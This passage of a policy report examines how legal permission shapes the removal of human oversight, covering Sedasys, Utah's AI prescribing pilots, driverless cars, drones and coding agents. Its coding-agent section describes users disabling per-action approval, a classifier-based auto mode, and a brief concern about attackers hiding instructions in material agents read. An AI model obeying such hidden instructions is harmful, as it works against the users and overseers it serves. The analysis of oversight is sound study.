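The requirement to have a specialist available also reduced the savings. The machine was supposed to cut the cost of sedation from $2,000 per procedure to between $150 and $200, according to Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016). If keeping an anesthesia professional on call cost a clinic $2,000 a day, for example, that would add $100 to each procedure at 20 procedures a day, or $500 at four. A large hospital already had anesthesia professionals in the building,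 but it would have been buying a machine to do the work of its own anesthesia department.

The way insurers paid for sedation gave hospitals another reason to hesitate. At the time, insurers generally paid an anesthesiologist separately, while the colonoscopy fee already covered sedation by the examining doctor's own team. A hospital that switched to Sedasys could therefore end up paying for the machine while the insurer saved the anesthesiologist's fee.

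Sedasys went on sale in October 2014. By mid-2015 four hospitals were using it, Gizmodo reported, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in March 2016. *Case study*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, lists the cause as a lack of demand, and cites opposition from anesthesiologists and the small number of procedures the machine could be used for. *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system*, in Becker's ASC Review, adds that the company was restructuring its device business. Sedasys also had a serious recall in May 2015, after the control unit's plastic was damaged by disinfectants not mentioned in the instructions (ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*). With so few hospitals and so many problems at once, nobody can say how much each problem contributed to the withdrawal.

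### What set the pace

Neither product could be sold until the FDA allowed it, so no US clinic could buy IDx-DR for routine screening before 2018. The FDA's terms also mattered, since Sedasys might have sold better if it had been approved for more procedures and had not required a specialist on call. But the FDA let both products do their main task without a specialist present, and neither displaced many specialists in the years that followed.

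Payment probably explains most of the slow growth of automated eye exams. The heart-scan analysis that dominates the claims had billing codes three years before the eye exams did. A physician still interprets the result, so the analysis did not threaten anyone's role. However, claims data exaggerate the importance of payment because they include only billed uses. KFF Health News also lists technical obstacles, concerns about equity, and the difficulty of fitting AI into clinics' existing systems.

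Professional resistance seems to depend on who loses work. Anesthesiologists opposed Sedasys, which would have taken over cases they were paid for. Eye specialists had less to fear from IDx-DR, which sends them patients, and the American Academy of Ophthalmology objected that Medicare's low payment for the automated exam would limit adoption. Sedasys's maker also had to persuade hospitals where anesthesiologists had influence, while IDx-DR could be sold to primary care practices that employed no eye specialists.

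Clinical need has driven adoption less than one might expect. The software was still uncommon in 2023, even though up to half of Medicare's diabetic patients missed their yearly exam, and far more did in some poor areas. Need has more bearing on whether the software replaces clinicians, because software that examines patients who had no exam before does not replace anyone.

Liability could become a further limit on replacing clinicians. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers lobbied the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). A clinic that expects to pay for the software's mistakes has a reason to keep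 a clinician checking it, even after the FDA has allowed it to work alone.

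## What happened when Utah waived its laws to let AI prescribe?

Utah lets AI prescribing systems work without a clinician only in stages, whereas the FDA allowed IDx-DR to do so from its first day on the market. Utah's agreements with AI companies set how many prescriptions a physician must approve in advance before the software may send them to a pharmacy on its own. These agreements are the most direct test available of whether explicit permission removes human oversight, and so far permission seems to have removed very little. In August 2026, ten months after Utah signed its first prescribing agreement, with the company Doctronic, a physician still approved every renewal.

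### What the state agreed to

A 2024 law lets the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", which permit a company to use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with that use" (Utah Code, 2024). According to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the relief can be an exemption, a cap on penalties, time to correct a breach before any penalty, or a safe harbor for companies that keep to negotiated standards. Applicants submit a short proposal and then a long one, typically 20 to 50 pages, which outside clinicians and technical experts review. Applicants also let the office try the product and look for ways to make it fail.

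Doctronic offers a free medical chatbot and $39 video visits with physicians. It signed its agreement in October 2025, and the state announced the program in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms, and all three parties signed it despite its title. For twelve months, Doctronic's software may authorize a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's prescription, and the state's Division of Professional Licensing will not take action against the company for doing this without a license. The agreement also relaxes parts of telehealth law, including the duty to keep a medical record for each patient.

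Under another clause, the division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the software authorized, as long as the physician had no direct contact with the patient. The office's public FAQ describes the licensing standards for these physicians as "untouched". The standards remain, but the division has agreed not to enforce some of them. A patient can still sue, so a physician could be liable for a prescription they never read. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the state has removed one of the ways the physician could take the blame.

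Most of the relief consists of promises not to enforce the law, so the agreement works much like a no-action letter. But it is a firmer commitment than a letter from agency staff because the head of the licensing division signed it. In return, Doctronic must report each month how many renewals its software accepted and refused, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of.

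### From a request to the pharmacy

Suppose a woman in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. She opens a free account, proves her identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle. The software compares the label with her record at Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks why she takes the drug and whether it is working, and checks for side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses.

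If her answers fit the guidelines, the software recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the software passes her case to a physician. The software is not allowed to change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance. She or her pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

The software can renew about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. To support its application, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time. Planning treatment for an urgent-care patient is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months, so the state still needed evidence from real renewals.

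### Does 250 count patients or prescriptions?

The signed agreement required a physician to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would review every renewal after it was sent. From then on, they would review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

Utah has since changed the first threshold. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now counts prescriptions, and each group of medications advances separately after 250 in that group. The office describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, which doesn't match the signed text. The office must also approve each move out of the first phase, so reaching 250 does not automatically end prior approval.

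The sources also disagree about the second phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10 percent of cases, but the agreement requires a review of every case. The agreement is the more reliable source, unless the parties have amended this part too.

Counting prescriptions instead of patients could make the test shorter or longer. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return for a second or third prescription. If the average patient renewed two drugs, a test of 250 patients would cover 500 renewals, twice as many as a test of 250 prescriptions. But requiring 250 prescriptions in every drug group makes the test longer. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, such as heart drugs and eye drugs. If the new groups follow those classes, physicians will have to approve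 at least 2,250 renewals before prior approval ends for all of them.

Prior approval would then end much sooner for some patients than for others. If Doctronic handled 50 renewals of heart drugs a month, that group would reach 250 in five months. At two renewals of glaucoma drops a month, the eye drugs would take more than ten years, far longer than the agreement can last.

### The first five months

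In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and at least one of the two agreed with the software 97 percent of the time.

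Out of 1,000 requests, the software would recommend about 720 renewals. The first physician would accept 655 of them and question 65. The second would approve about 43 of those 65, leaving 22 that neither physician would approve without more information. Without physician review, all 22 would have gone to the pharmacy. Many might have been harmless, because a physician can want another blood test without having found that the drug is dangerous.

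The 97 percent figure makes the software look somewhat better than it was. The second physician saw only cases that the first had questioned, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If each physician questioned 9 percent of renewals at random, both would question the same one about 0.8 percent of the time (0.09 × 0.09). Both did so in 3 percent of cases, which suggests that some of these cases had real problems.

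*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, makes a more useful comparison. It reports that physicians agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but it does not show that the decisions were right, because the physicians judged each case from information the software had gathered. If the software never asked about dizziness, two physicians could approve a blood pressure drug that was making the patient faint. The FCA's robo-advice review raised the same problem with questionnaires that left out customers' debts.

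The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which wants to reach the next phase. The state has started an independent review, which would be most informative if the physicians decided each case before seeing the software's recommendation.

In the other 28 percent of cases, the software referred the patient to a physician instead of recommending renewal. Reviewers thought 69 percent of these referrals were right and 31 percent were too cautious. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the overall results very reasonable. But Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more drugs. A less cautious version would approve cases that the tested version had referred, so its agreement rate could be lower. The researchers who tested IDx-DR avoided this problem by freezing the software before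 the trial began.

### What 250 cases can establish

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If p is the chance that any one renewal contains a serious error, the chance of finding none in 250 is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at the usual 95 percent level of confidence:

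(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.2 percent.

That is about 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The true rate might be far lower, but 250 cases without a serious error are too few to show that. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives almost the same answer.

| Renewals with no serious error | Highest plausible rate | Errors per 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
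| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the highest plausible rate after 250 clean cases doubles to 2.4 percent. The calculation also treats the cases as independent, but three renewals for one patient could all contain the same mistake about that patient's kidneys. 2,250 clean renewals across nine groups would include only 250 for eye drugs, so they would not rule out a problem that affects eye drugs alone.

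Utah has not published a serious error rate for ordinary renewals, so the 1.2 percent rate is hard to interpret. It would be alarming if physicians made one serious error in 10,000 renewals, but unremarkable if they made one in 50. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that clinicians often approve ordinary requests from a queue, with little individual review.

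According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident about three months into the pilot, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements it reported as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. A physician could stop any bad renewal during this time, so the absence of incidents reflects both the software and the physicians. The disagreement ratings are better evidence about the software alone.

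As with the bank's loan files, later sampling would miss most individual errors. If the software handled 2,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 had a serious error, 24 patients would be affected in a year. A 10 percent sample would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one of those errors, but on average about 22 of the 24 patients would get no review.

### The licensing board asks for a suspension

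On April 20, 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing physicians, asked Utah to suspend the program immediately. The board wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because the physician must check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without that check, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

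The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. Officials also pointed out that the board is advisory and objected that its members had written the letter outside a public meeting.

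The board had good reason to complain about being left out, but there was little immediate danger while physicians approved everything. The state's main argument for continuing will no longer hold once prior approval ends, and the board was most worried about the period after that. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians, students and specialists, wrote to the board in June to support strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

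The criticism led to changes. In its May memorandum, the AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and it later removed butalbital, a headache drug. It also proposed tighter rules for other risky medicines. For example, a patient taking the blood thinner apixaban would answer questions about bleeding before every refill, see a physician after about 90 days, and then have a physician's review twice a year. Seeing a physician may protect the patient better than prior approval, because a physician who sees only the software's summary cannot test kidney function.

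The office was less strict about medical records. It considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full health record or arrange a free telehealth visit, but recommended only that the company be encouraged to do so. By one estimate, 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so many might have been unable to supply a record. The office also noted that a Utah pharmacist may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. But it acknowledged that a pharmacist talks to the patient in person, and that missing information matters most for long-term conditions, the kind Doctronic handles.

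The memorandum also criticized Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice waiver deleted and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot. It now bars companies in the program from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure. If Rogers is right that lawsuits made some medical devices safer, these rules could matter as much as the review phases.

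### Waiting for the second phase

In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare found it still in the first phase in August. The original twelve months ended in October, and any extension needed the office's approval. As of early December, neither the state nor the company appears to have announced an extension or a move to the second phase. The office expects companies to publish their current phase and the dates of any change every quarter, so Doctronic's reports should eventually show whether it moved to the second phase.

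Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* advertises authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", but the agreement grants that authority only for the later phases. A researcher who relied on this advertisement, or on the date the waiver was signed, would date the removal of physicians at least ten months too early.

Physicians therefore approved every renewal in advance throughout the period covered by published evidence, but their work had probably changed. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work", including taking the patient's history. A physician who once spent ten minutes on a renewal might now spend one. The agreement does not require Doctronic to report review time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much oversight each approval involves.

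This fits half of the earlier prediction about acts that are forbidden unless allowed. Before the waiver, the law required a human prescriber, and Utah's first approval then required more review than many ordinary renewals get. The other half, that the regulator would let the company remove reviewers in stages, has not visibly happened yet.

### From refills to first prescriptions

Other companies have followed Doctronic. Legion Health's software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, but not for controlled substances, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In October 2026 the state added three pilots, covering refills, first prescriptions for acne and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). It also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push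 with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). Utah's slides for the medical board mention about 40 more proposals awaiting evaluation, which indicates how many companies want permission but not how many physicians the proposals would replace.

Nolla Health's acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the software diagnoses the condition and chooses the treatment. Utah requires more human review at the start.

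| | Doctronic: refills | Nolla: first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | One physician approves each renewal | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
| To end prior approval | 250 prescriptions in a drug group, good results and the office's approval | At least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases |
| Next | Physicians review every renewal afterward | Physicians review prescriptions afterward, every week |
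| Long term | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Physicians review at least 10% each month, plus every reported harm or clinical disagreement |

A hard stop is a rule that makes the software refuse or refer certain patients, such as those who are pregnant. Nolla's software may prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, and only to adults whose acne is not severe. These limits make a first prescription from Nolla less dangerous than it sounds. An acne cream prescribed by mistake will usually cause irritation, while a blood thinner refilled by mistake could cause a fatal bleed, even in a patient who has taken it for years.

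The 95 percent requirement is easier to judge than a plain count of cases, but the result depends on what counts as agreement. Doctronic's software would have failed if only the first physician's opinion counted (91 percent agreement) and passed if agreement with either physician was enough (97 percent). With two physicians reviewing every Nolla prescription, the state could count a case as agreement when both approve it or when at least one does. Requiring both approvals would keep prior approval in place longer.

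Nolla's agreement also requires the company to report a critical system failure or severe harm to a patient within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. Nolla will therefore need physicians available at short notice, even after it stops using them every day. If it grows from 100 prescriptions a week to 5,000 and keeps only enough physicians for the monthly sample, it may have to turn patients away after such an incident.

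### What Utah could not waive

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, so the only rules a state can promise not to enforce are its own. Doctronic's agreement leaves all federal law in force and makes the company responsible for any federal permits it needs.

Federal device law is the main obstacle, because it exempts clinical decision support software only if the software leaves the decision to a clinician. Doctronic's product could therefore become a medical device under federal law if physicians stopped approving renewals in advance, just as the state's relief took full effect. Federal law also requires a prescription from a licensed practitioner, which may be one reason every renewal still carries a physician's name.

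The FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah has therefore given explicit permission, while the FDA is exercising enforcement discretion. The FDA's position gives the company less protection because, unlike Utah's, it comes with no agreement, expiry date or conditions the company can meet to stay protected.

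Even so, an informal signal can decide whether a company goes ahead. Suppose a prescribing company, like the bank in the earlier example, acts only if it puts the chance of a penalty below 20 percent. It estimates a 40 percent chance of a state penalty without a waiver. It puts the chance of a federal penalty at 25 percent, or 5 percent if the FDA signals that it will not act.

| What the company has | Chance of at least one penalty |
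|---|---|
| Neither | 55% |
| The FDA's signal only | 43% |
| Utah's waiver only | 25% |
| Both | 5% |

The company goes ahead only if it has Utah's waiver and the FDA is lenient. A researcher who attributed the whole change to the waiver would miss the FDA's role, and a state that copied the waiver under a stricter FDA might attract no companies.

Because of the signal, Doctronic also avoids the cost of FDA review, but it does not get the protection from lawsuits that comes with premarket approval. A patient harmed by its software could argue that the company should have sought FDA review. If such a case drew enough attention, the FDA could start enforcing the device rules months before the state agreement expired, and Utah could not prevent it.

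## What do driverless cars, drones and coding agents show about permission?

No company in Utah has publicly reached the stage at which its software prescribes without a physician's prior approval. Cars, drones and coding agents are further along. Thousands of taxis now run with nobody in the driver's seat, police officers fly drones they cannot see, and programmers let AI agents run commands without approving each one. These cases are a closer measure of the removal of people than funding or approval times are.

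Automated cars were probably legal in most of the US before any state wrote rules for them, but federal rules forbid flying a drone out of sight without special permission. No regulator requires a person to approve what a coding agent does.

### Were driverless cars legal all along?

Google began testing automated cars on California's roads in 2009, when no state had a law about them. Newspapers often described such cars as illegal, but *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States*, by the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2014), started from the principle that people may do whatever the law does not prohibit. Smith looked for a prohibition in the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, federal vehicle safety regulations and the vehicle codes of all fifty states, and concluded that letting a computer steer, brake and accelerate without real-time human input was "probably legal".

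The argument is weaker for an empty car. The Geneva Convention requires every vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times, and Smith thought a person able to intervene would probably satisfy this requirement. A safety driver behind the wheel can clearly intervene, but an employee in a distant office may not be able to.

States could also read the same laws differently. In an interview excerpted in Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?*, Smith called this "a question of interpretation or enforcement discretion" and expected supportive states to find the cars legal and resistant states to find them illegal. In 2015 Smith said that rules become "more onerous" once a state adopts a specific framework, according to Stanford CIS's *As self-driving cars come to more states, regulators take a back seat*. If so, safety drivers should have disappeared sooner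 in states that stayed silent than in states that issued permits.

### One company in three states

California introduced permits in stages. From September 2014, a company needed a permit to test with a safety driver. From April 2018, it could apply for a second permit to test with nobody in the car if it kept a communication link to a remote operator and gave the police a plan for dealing with the vehicle. It needed a third permit to open the service to the public, and approval from the state's utilities commission to carry passengers and charge them.

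Arizona required much less. Its governor invited companies to test in 2015. A second executive order, in March 2018, first required them to confirm in writing that a car without a driver would obey traffic law and could stop safely if its system failed. Texas passed a law in 2017 that let driverless cars operate if they had registration, insurance and a crash recorder and could obey traffic law. It required no permit until 2026, when a newer law began requiring state authorization for commercial driverless service.

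Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has operated in all three states.

| Waymo's service | State permit for an empty car | First trips without a driver | Driverless rides open to paying customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix area, Arizona | None required | Autumn 2017 | October 2020 |
| San Francisco, California | First California permit in October 2018 | March 2022 | August 2023 |
| Austin, Texas | None required until 2026 | One ride in October 2015; regular trips from 2024 | March 2025 |

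California's rules probably caused some delay at the start. When Waymo took its drivers out in part of the Phoenix area in 2017, California did not yet allow anyone to do the same. Waymo received a California permit in 2018, at first for a few towns south of San Francisco, but it did not run driverless trips in the city for more than three years after that. Its rival Cruise received a driverless testing permit in October 2020 and was running empty cars in San Francisco by December. A company that was ready could therefore remove its drivers there well before Waymo did.

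Permits make it even harder to explain what happened in Texas. In October 2015, before the state had any law on automated driving, Google sent a blind man through Austin alone in a car with no steering wheel. The company could apparently remove the driver for one carefully prepared trip. It didn't sell driverless rides in the city until nine years later, although Texas required no permit during that time. San Francisco already had the service by then.

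Phoenix also had a long gap between the first empty cars and public driverless service, about three years compared with 17 months in San Francisco. Waymo opened a taxi service in Phoenix in December 2018 but kept safety drivers in most of the cars until 2020. The shorter gap in San Francisco suggests that technical readiness mattered more than permits once California had begun to issue them. It does not show that permits sped anything up, because Waymo had more experience by the time it reached San Francisco.

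Permits may still have influenced where the technology matured. Waymo did much of its early driverless work on the wide, sunny streets around Phoenix, partly because Arizona's rules were light. If California had allowed empty cars in 2017, Waymo might have learned to handle San Francisco's hills and fog sooner.

### Where the driverless cars are now

Strict permits have not kept driverless cars out of California, which has about half of Waymo's fleet. Bloomberg estimated that in September Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, compared with more than 500 in Phoenix and more than 300 in Austin (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It offers service in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to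 Herger (2026) in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*.

The fleet figures show that a company will go through a staged permit process to reach a large market, but not that permits help, because big, rich cities attract driverless taxis whatever the rules are.

California's permits also produce better data. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports utilities commission figures showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. The cars were empty for nearly half their miles, so they drove much further without a driver than the number of rides suggests.

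Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, notes that Waymo needs more vehicles and also teleoperators to help its driverless cars from a distance. If one teleoperator looks after 40 cars, a fleet of 4,000 needs 100 teleoperators on duty at a time instead of 4,000 drivers. When a car waits for a teleoperator's answer, a person approves that one maneuver in advance, but not the rest of the trip.

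### Drivers who stayed or came back

Some companies kept a person in the car when the law did not require one. Tesla began selling robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. Waymo had already been carrying paying customers there for months with nobody in the front, under the same Texas law. Tesla probably trusted its system less, or had more to lose from an early crash.

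The truck company Aurora started driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. Within weeks, and without any involvement from the state, it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer had asked for one.

In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company then halted driverless trips everywhere, including in Texas and Arizona. When it resumed automated driving in Phoenix in 2024, it used safety drivers, though Arizona law did not require them. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. California's permit system thus helped bring drivers back in Arizona, because the suspension damaged Cruise's reputation as well as its legal position.

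A driver in the seat does not always provide oversight, either. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. That outcome resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although this driver could have braked.

### Keeping a drone in sight

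Drone law starts from the opposite position. Since 2016, the main federal rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, has required a pilot or a chain of observers to keep the drone in view for the whole flight. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, they watch where it is going and look out for other aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive this requirement if the operator shows that the flight will be safe without it.

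Suppose a police department wants to send a drone to a car crash three miles away. Without a waiver, it needs officers along the route to watch the sky. With a waiver, it doesn't need those officers, but a pilot still flies the drone and can do so from a desk at the station.

GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), from the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that under most waivers a radio receiver replaces the observers by picking up the position signals other aircraft broadcast. The receiver can detect a plane miles away, farther than most observers could. But it cannot detect a glider or crop duster that broadcasts nothing, which an observer might see, so some operators add cameras, microphones or radar. With most of this equipment the pilot still has to steer the drone away, although some drones can now do that themselves.

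### Counting the waivers

The FAA removes expired waivers from its public list, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 107 Waivers*, so nobody can use the list to count how many were issued each year. Early totals are also misleading because more than 95 percent of the roughly 3,600 waivers issued by January 2020 were for flying at night.

In Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*, the president of a trade association for drone companies reports 809 waivers of all kinds in 2024, up 256 percent, which implies about 227 in 2023. Only 203 of the 2024 waivers allowed flights beyond the pilot's sight. The association estimates that the FAA approved 9 percent of applications in 2023 and 19 percent in 2024. It was lobbying for a general rule and had an interest in making waivers look scarce, but the FAA does hold applicants back if it refuses about four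 in five applications.

Police and fire departments have had a faster way to get a drone waiver since April 2025. According to DroneXL (2026), they can now email the FAA a prepared checklist instead of writing a safety case, which took months. The FAA cleared several of the first applications within two or three days. About 87 percent of applicants choose the simpler option, which keeps the drone below 200 feet or close above rooftops. The rest may fly up to 400 feet but need approved equipment for detecting other aircraft. A waiver lasts four years.

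The digital rights group EFF obtained the list of agencies with these waivers. Over 1,000 agencies had received one by February 2026, compared with 976 similar waivers in the previous seven years. Approvals therefore rose from about 12 a month to about 100.

| Period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,229 | Approvals for operations beyond sight, by all legal routes |
| 2023 | 26,870 | The same |
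| 2024 | 203 | Waivers of the sight rule under Part 107 |
| 2018 to April 2025 | 976 | Waivers for emergency-response drones |
| April 2025 to February 2026 | Over 1,000 | Public safety agencies with the new waiver |

The first two rows come from a government inspector's audit that Commercial UAV News describes, and they are not comparable with the others. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reports that the same series could exceed one million by 2027, so the auditors may have been counting flights rather than legal documents.

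The eightfold jump in April 2025 is good evidence that the old procedure had been holding departments back. The FAA still required a waiver but made it easier to get, and drones did not improve enough that month to explain the increase. Rogers found a similar jump in submissions when the FDA put medical devices under lighter rules.

Waivers don't show how often drones fly, because some departments on the list have not started a drone program, and the FAA does not require those that have to report their routine activity. The best hint of actual use is an estimate from Axon, which sells such drones, that a police or fire drone takes off about every 30 seconds in the US. That would be nearly 2,900 flights a day.

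EFF sees the new waivers as part of a shift from drones that people fly to drones that AI flies, but the fast procedure still assumes one pilot for each drone. A department that wants one officer to run four drones needs individual approval from the FAA, which only 14 agencies had in March 2026. Departments have therefore dropped observers quickly, since permission to do so is easy to get, but have mostly kept their pilots, whose removal requires permission that is harder to get.

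### The rule that should replace the waivers

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. It would end the need for case-by-case waivers and let companies put staff in charge of largely automated flights in place of a licensed pilot for each drone. This staffing change would affect human oversight more than any waiver has so far.

The government has repeatedly missed its deadlines for the Part 108 rule. A presidential order required the final rule by February 1, 2026, but that date passed without one (DroneXL, June 2026). Congress set a separate deadline of December 7. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule had been under White House review since July 10 and was still there on December 3.

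Much of the dispute is about who must give way. Drones currently yield to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would often have to yield to the drone, though not near airports or over the most crowded areas. The drone's receiver cannot detect such an aircraft, so the proposal would shift the duty to avoid a collision to the aircraft's pilot. GAO cites a hang gliding association's objection that its members cannot avoid something so small and fast that they can barely see it.

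A drone company without a waiver has had to keep its observers throughout this delay, as one would expect where an act is forbidden unless the regulator allows it. The delay has hindered police departments less, because they could get the new waiver in the meantime.

### Coding agents and the approve button

A coding agent writes and edits software, runs commands and tests the result. No regulator has said whether a person must approve these steps, and a programmer needs no license to skip the approval. The company that makes the agent decides how much approval it requires by default. Anthropic set its agent, Claude Code, to ask for manual approval of each action, according to its own study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, as reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026).

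Users of coding agents can turn off approval requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports the main result of a study of millions of interactions: people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, while people with around 750 sessions used it more than 40 percent of the time. This is one of the few direct measurements of users giving up prior approval, and no regulator's permission was involved.

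Anthropic describes the rise as a "steady accumulation of trust", but some of it may have other causes. Programmers who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session, so the experienced group contains more enthusiasts. The models also improved while these users were gaining experience. To separate these explanations, Anthropic could follow the same people over time and compare their settings just before and after a new model comes out.

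Experienced users kept watching the agent. Anthropic found that they interrupted it in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They had moved from approving each step beforehand to stepping in when something looked wrong. In the terms used for banks, this is a change from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight.

The approval they gave up was fairly weak, since users accept 93 percent of the requests they see, according to Anthropic. At that rate, someone who gets 50 requests in an afternoon would still refuse three or four. Some of those refusals may be matters of taste, such as preferring a different file name, but others may prevent damage.

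Anthropic has since added an "auto mode", which lets an action go ahead if software classifies it as safe enough. The programmer Simon Willison considers this better than asking for an "OK" every few steps, because people stop reading the requests. He also points out that auto mode would have allowed the action in 11 percent of the cases under discussion, and he worries most about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

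Anthropic's study concludes that models could handle more freedom than people give them. A bank's lawyers might say the same of a lending model when explaining why the bank keeps its loan officers, but programmers face no regulator, so their caution must come from the risk of broken software, habit or their employers' rules.

### How much code still needs a person?

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. The other 12 percent or so of changes needed no human steering or contribution.

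This figure and Anthropic's 40 percent measure different things, so they need not conflict. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a payment form, turns on automatic approval and goes to lunch. The agent edits the code. When the programmer comes back, she sees that the form now rejects foreign addresses and asks for a correction. Anthropic would count this as a session with full automatic approval, while Google DeepMind would count it as a code change that a person steered.

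Many companies also have a colleague read each change before it reaches customers. If they keep that review, automatic approval removes a person from the individual steps but not from the final decision. A bank would have a similar arrangement if it let an agent gather documents freely but still had an officer approve the loan. Neither company's figure measures how carefully anyone reads the finished code.

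### What the three cases can support

Human oversight seems to have ended sooner where the law was less strict. Coding agents needed no legal permission, and within months people stopped approving their actions in advance. Drone operators needed a waiver to fly without observers, and stopped using observers when waivers became easy to get. But legislators tend to restrict activities that can kill people, so strict laws usually apply where mistakes do the most harm, and the difference in pace may be due to that harm rather than the law.

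| | Cars | Drones | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stepped back | Safety driver | Observers along the route | User who approved each action |
| Who remains | Teleoperators | Usually one pilot per drone | User who can interrupt, and often a reviewer |
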